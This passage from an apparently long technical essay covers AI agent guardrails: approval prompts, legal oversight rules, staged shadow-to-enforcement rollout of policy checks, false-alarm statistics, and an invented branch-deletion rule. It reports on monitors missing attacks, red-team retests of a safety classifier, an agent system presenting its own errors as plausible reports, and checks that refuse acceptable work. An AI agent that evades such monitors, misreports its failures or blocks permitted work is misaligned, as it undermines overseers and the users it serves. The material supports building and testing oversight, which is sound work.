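A majority vote would have destroyed the tables. Caper's refusal deserved more weight because it rested on a fact that the other deciders lacked. Yet the refusal could have been a false alarm, since some migrations are meant to delete old tables and would shrink the file in the same way. Only the user can settle that, and a prompt that describes the observed effect, such as "This migration deletes three tables and there is no backup. Continue?", is much more informative than one that shows only `make migrate`.

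The case also shows that the first step doesn't define "routine, recoverable work" clearly enough. If it means any change inside the project folder, the command runs without review and deletes the tables. If it means changes that the system can undo, the sandbox has to keep a snapshot of the database as well as the code. If the database runs on a remote server, the operator can't use a local trial run, but a rule could block every migration until a program confirms that a recent backup exists.

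A person may also disagree with a model's refusal. In Codex, a user can approve one recently denied action. According to OpenAI, this approval covers a single retry of exactly that action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still refuse it if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. Yan's results support some limit on overrides, because people approved much of the overreach that the model had flagged.

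When a person refuses an action, the scope of the refusal is less clear. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password. If the user means the broader refusal but the agent assumes the narrower one, the agent will look for another route, and the user may reasonably feel ignored. A prompt could offer the two refusals as separate choices, and the operator could then turn the broader one into a rule for the rest of the session.

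Some systems settle every conflict by taking the strictest verdict, as Yan's software does when several rules apply to the same call. This is easy to explain, but false alarms add up. If three independent checks each wrongly stop 1% of acceptable actions, together they stop about 3%. An operator could reserve this method for irreversible actions. For the rest, each decider can forward only the cases it can't settle, which also keeps down the number of questions for people.

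### Human oversight in law and practice

Companies that build agents have told the United States government that asking people about every action doesn't work well. In responses to a consultation, Microsoft argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, and Perplexity and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness. All three sell agents and would benefit from fewer interruptions, but the tests and surveys of human approval point to the same conclusion. Singapore's government framework for agents asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval and names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

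Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action.

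The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a 2026 amendment moved the start date for the high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations.

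An agent that tidies a code repository would normally fall outside these rules, while one that screens job applicants would probably fall under them. Approval prompts alone are unlikely to be enough for the screening agent, because they don't let a person stop actions that run without a prompt. The operator also needs a separate way to halt the agent and reverse what it has done.

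## Moving from observation to blocking

The writer of a new rule doesn't yet know how much legitimate work it will block, and enforcing it on everybody at once could disrupt a lot of that work before anyone finds out. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) propose introducing a rule engine in four stages: observe, shadow, selective enforcement and broad enforcement. They built and benchmarked such an engine, but they don't report taking it through the four stages in a real organisation.

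### The four stages

Their description is short. The table adds reviewers and conditions for moving on, which each operator would have to adapt.

| Stage | What the system records | Who reviews it | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Every proposed action in one format, with no verdict | The policy owner and the engineer who maintains the tools | The log holds every fact the rule needs |
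| Shadow | The rule's verdict beside what actually happened | The policy owner and somebody who didn't write the rule | False alarms stay under a ceiling, and the rule catches known bad cases |
| Selective enforcement | Blocks, questions to people, overrides, and what the agent does after a refusal | The same two, with the users whose work the rule stops | People keep up with the questions, and the team has practised switching the rule off |
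| Broad enforcement | The same, with every change of policy version | The policy owner, on a fixed schedule | None, but a rise in false alarms sends the rule back to shadow |

A rule can't work if the engine never receives the fact it depends on, so the observation stage matters even though it is easy to skip. In the shadow stage, reviewers concentrate on cases where the verdict differs from existing practice. For selective enforcement, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would switch on narrow rules for well-understood actions and leave ambiguous actions to people. They also advise keeping the log format unchanged throughout so that teams can compare months.

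Uber follows a similar path with its guardrail on messages. Pal and colleagues report that a new policy first runs in shadow on a sample of traffic, then enforces its verdicts in a limited rollout, and only then becomes the active policy. The same frozen copy goes through every stage. Any edit requires a new copy, which starts again from offline tests. An independent person approves each activation, and if the new policy causes trouble, Uber goes back to the previous copy.

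Shadow mode does not stop harmful actions. The operator should therefore keep an existing control, such as manual approval, for any irreversible action while the rule is in shadow mode.

### Nous on live traffic

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, report a shadow trial of their guardrail, Nous, which combines fixed rules with a model reviewer. Nous ran beside an existing rule-based system in production for at least 11 days and judged 30,204 calls. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of them. They disagreed on 161 calls, all of which Nous flagged and the older system passed. Zhang and Jiang count 157 of these flags as correct detections and four as false alarms.

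Four false alarms in 30,204 calls is about one in 7,500. But the reviewer was the developer of Nous, who knew its decisions and checked only a sample of the 157 detections. The paper doesn't give the sample's size. Most of the detections and all four false alarms involved an agent that read something and then sent it somewhere, so the verdict depended on whether the recipient was legitimate. A reviewer who already knows the system's decision can easily lean towards it in these cases. If a fifth of the 157 detections were also false alarms, the total would be about 35, nearly nine times the reported number but still only 0.12% of calls.

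The trial also provides no miss rate, because the paper reports no review of the roughly 30,000 calls on which the systems agreed. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Nous wrongly flagged two of 97 harmless tasks but stopped only four of 27 attacks. A check can therefore look excellent in shadow mode mainly because it rarely flags anything. After the trial, the operator made Nous the primary check. Zhang and Jiang report seeing no regressions but give no counts.

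### A check that stayed silent

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026), an independent researcher, describes an observer that reads an agent system's reports and looks for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible content. In one earlier incident, the system had written up an error page as a "platform crisis". The observer gave reviewers almost nothing to look at. It doesn't check tool calls, and its "enforcing" mode lowers a quality score and alerts a person but blocks nothing, so the trial is useful here mainly for its method.

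Wu pre-registered the rollout, which means fixing the criteria for promotion before looking at the shadow data. There were three:

- No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
- The observer has made at least one confirmed catch, or has raised no flags at all.
- Quiet days cost almost nothing to run.

On its first production run, the observer flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat, and Wu corrected the rule the same day. The observer did not fire during the registered 26-day shadow period that followed. It met the criteria, and Wu promoted it. It did not fire on the next 12 recorded days either. Wu reports live precision as undefined rather than 100% because there were no flags to divide by.

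The lack of alarms is some evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since every harmless report gave the observer a chance to misfire. But we can't infer from it that the observer catches bad reports, because nothing in the log shows that any passed through it. In offline tests, the observer caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. On 18 August, after the observer had spent over three weeks in enforcing mode without firing, a person reading a routine report noticed two wrong source labels that it had missed.

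A disconnected check would leave the same empty log, and Wu nearly had one. While preparing the promotion, Wu found that the observer's startup program never loaded the mode setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode after being "switched on". On the first day of enforcement, the observer's verdicts arrived too late to affect the score.

Testers can detect both faults by planting a bad case and confirming that the block or alert happens. Wu also disables each rule in turn and checks whether the failure it guards against then gets through. If the failure is still caught, the rule adds nothing to catching it.

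### How many clean calls are enough

Suppose a rule's true false-alarm rate is *f*. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* benign calls is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

If a rule raises no false alarm in *n* benign calls, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a maximum rate of 1%, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the exact figure of 299 clean trials, and a maximum of 0.1% needs about 3,000. By the same calculation, Wu's 26 silent days are consistent with a false alarm on up to about 11% of days.

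Demanding zero false alarms is strict. A rule with a true rate of 0.03%, well under the 0.1% ceiling, has only a 41% chance of getting through 3,000 benign calls without one. The operator can allow a few false alarms in exchange for a longer trial:

| False alarms allowed | Upper limit on the rate (95%) | Benign calls needed for a 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
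| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 4 | 9.2/*n* | 9,200 |

With the last row, the same rule would pass about 85% of the time. The operator must choose a row before the trial begins, because extending the trial after each false alarm gives a poor rule extra chances to pass.

The calls also have to be of a kind the rule could plausibly flag. An agent can make 3,000 tool calls without deleting a branch, and a rule about branch deletion would pass that trial without being tested. Repeated calls also provide less evidence than varied ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials, and 3,000 deletions by the same nightly script are closer to one observation than to 3,000.

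*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that a count of zero adverse events means little unless somebody looked for them thoroughly. For a guardrail, a thorough search means judging every flagged call, preferably without knowing which version of the rule flagged it.

The count has to restart whenever somebody edits the rule. A rule whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-call test. If a team tests ten versions that all have that rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

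Measuring how well a rule catches bad actions requires a separate test on known bad cases, and the same arithmetic applies. A rule that catches 30 out of 30 could still miss up to about 10% of bad cases.

### One rule through the four stages

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. The company's agents delete about 1,000 remote branches a week, and the policy owner wants a rule that protects colleagues' work. The company keeps a copy of every deleted branch for 30 days, so it can let deletions run during the trial.

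For two weeks, the system only logs deletions. Of 2,000 deletions, 1,400 remove temporary branches that the agents made, 500 remove merged branches, and 100 remove branches with unmerged work. In 60 log entries, the user's message is missing because one chat program doesn't pass it on. An engineer fixes the program and confirms that the next 500 entries are complete, and the team then moves to shadow mode.

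Version 1 of the rule forbids the agent to delete any branch that the user hasn't named. In a week it flags 820 of 1,000 deletions. Reviewers check 50 of the flagged deletions and find that 49 were fine. The policy owner then narrows the rule, so that version 2 forbids a deletion only if the branch contains somebody else's unmerged work and the user hasn't named it. Version 2 flags 46 deletions the next week, and the reviewers ask the authors of those branches whether they still wanted the branches. Twelve of the flags were right and 34 were wrong. Thirty of the wrong ones came from a nightly job that discards failed builds, and in the other four somebody had already copied the work to another branch.

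Version 3 exempts the nightly job and recognises copied work. The team restarts the count, leaving out the exempt job. Over the next 3,100 deletions, the rule raises 31 flags, all correct. With no false alarms in the 3,069 benign deletions, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.098%, just under the ceiling of 0.1%. The team also replays 30 harmful deletions that nobody used in writing the rule, and the rule catches 27. In the other three, the user had named the branch but meant the local copy, which this rule can't detect.

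The rule now blocks deletions, but only in five of the company's 40 repositories. In four weeks it refuses five deletions, all correctly. After four of the refusals, the agent asks the user what to do. After the fifth it abandons the whole cleanup, so the engineer rewrites the refusal message to explain that the other branches can still be deleted. Shadow mode could not have revealed how the agent reacts to a refusal. Deletions of the user's own unmerged work still go to the user, who approves 18 of 20 after a median wait of six minutes.

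The team extends the rule to all 40 repositories. Over the next 13 weeks, it raises six false alarms in about 13,000 deletions, or 0.05%. Then several teams adopt squash merging, which combines a branch's changes into one new commit. Git no longer recognises the old branch as merged, so the rule raises 15 false alarms in a week.

The team agreed in advance to return the rule to shadow mode after four false alarms in one week. If the false-alarm rate were at the 0.1% ceiling, 1,000 deletions a week would produce about one false alarm, and four or more would occur by chance in about 2% of weeks. The policy owner puts the rule back in shadow mode the same day, and people approve deletions of colleagues' branches by hand until version 4 has passed the test.

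### Testing a change before it takes effect

The rule in the example began to fail even though nobody had edited it, so policy files need testing regularly as well as after every change. Version control shows who changed what, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also attach a fingerprint of the current policy to every decision. An investigator can then rerun an old request under the policy in force at the time to explain the decision, or under a new policy to see what would change.

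Before promoting a new version, they recommend producing a "decision diff", which lists the recorded cases that the new version would newly allow, refuse or send to a person. The diff is often more informative than the edited text, since a one-word edit can reverse thousands of decisions.

Replaying past calls through a rule takes little work because the calls already exist. *AgentAssay* (2026) explains that some tests can be done with stored records, while others require running the agent again. Stored records are usually enough to show how a rule would handle a past call, but seeing what the agent does after a new refusal requires a new run. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that replays a recorded incident and runs only chosen parts live, such as a changed gate, so a team can check its fix against the incident that prompted it.

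Even with a perfect recording, replay has limits, because past traffic contains only what the old policy let in and a new policy changes what arrives later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses these limits for systems that schedule agents' work, but they apply equally to guardrails. If users stopped asking agents to clean up branches because an old rule always blocked the request, last month's log has few such requests. A new policy version should therefore still go through shadow mode and a limited rollout.

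A team also needs a fixed set of bad calls that every version must refuse. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which proposes such tests but doesn't evaluate them in use, warns against automatically replacing the expected results with whatever the system did last, because that would record each new fault as correct behaviour. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends rerunning both the old and new versions when the test cases change, since their earlier scores are no longer comparable.

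Some test cases have to stay hidden from whoever changes a guardrail, because a change can fix the known attacks without improving detection of any others. Apollo Research retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Testing only the earlier misses would not have revealed these losses.

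The losses matter more for a check that already misses few attacks. Suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. The change would catch 60 of those and lose about 18 of the other 880, so misses would fall to about 78. If the old version had missed only 20, the change would gain 10 and lose about 20, so misses would rise to about 30. The change breaks even when the old version misses about 4% of attacks.

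Anthropic's account doesn't cover what happened to false alarms, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more calls of every kind. A held-out set should include harmless calls as well as attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures either. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new version of a reviewer or when the agents themselves become riskier.

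Retraining a model reviewer can make it lose old abilities in the same way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail whose developers train each version from the original base model, on examples from every past scenario. If a version performs badly, they return to the previous one, and none of the bad training carries over.

### Exceptions and demotion

Exceptions tend to outlast the reasons for them. Each one should name a person or team who will answer for it and a date when it ends. The nightly job in the example might have this entry:

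```
exception: failed-build-cleanup
rule:      protect-colleagues-work, version 3
allows:    nightly job deletes branches under failed-builds/
owner:     release engineering
expires:   2027-01-31
```

The entry covers one job and one group of branches. A broader exception, such as letting the release team's agents delete anything, would have removed the same false alarms but also much of the protection. A week or two before the expiry date, the owner can replay recent calls without the exception. If the decisions stay the same, the exception can lapse. If the rule would stop the nightly job again, the owner can renew the exception or change the job before a build fails.

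A rule that goes back to shadow mode keeps its log, so the team can see whether a repair works on the calls that caused the trouble. If the rule guards against an irreversible action, the team needs to decide beforehand what will replace it. Otherwise, a burst of false alarms can lead somebody to remove the only protection in a hurry.

### Measures of operator load

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues treat reviewers' capacity as part of the control system. If a policy sends reviewers too many low-risk cases, they may bypass it or approve mechanically, so an operator should measure reviewers' workload as well as the rule's errors.

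| Measure | How to count it | What a rise can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Queue delay | Time from request to decision, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | Too many requests, or nobody on duty |
| False reviews | Share of acceptable actions that the system sends to a person | The rule is too broad or lacks a fact |
| Overrides | Share of refusals that a person reverses | The refusals are wrong, or people reverse them by habit |
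| Repeated reasons | Number of requests for each rule and reason | One missing exception, fact or tool |

The false-review rate also depends on the denominator. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their engine on 150 invented cases that two people had labelled. It wrongly allowed none, but it sent 30 cases for human review that both people would have allowed. The paper reports a false-review rate of 20% because it divides by all 150 cases. Only 80 of those cases were acceptable, so the engine sent 37.5% of the acceptable actions for unnecessary review. The team's own draft labels had also marked 30 cases for review that the two people then allowed, which suggests that the policy was more cautious than the labellers. A shadow trial can reveal this kind of difference before reviewers have to handle the extra cases.

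Overrides are the hardest of these measures to interpret, because a tired reviewer may reverse a correct refusal. Recording how long each decision took helps a little, since a reversal after two seconds probably involved no investigation. A second person can also check a sample of the overrides. Counts of refusals are hard to interpret too, because they don't show how many refusals were correct. For example, Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks.

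False alarms that recur for the same reason are often the quickest to address. In the invented example, one nightly job caused 30 of the 34 false alarms. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' engine sends every action it doesn't recognise to a person, and they advise treating frequent requests of this kind as a sign that the policy needs a new category. Letting unrecognised actions through would shorten the queue faster, but in their benchmark it raised the share of cases the engine wrongly allowed from zero to 12.8%.
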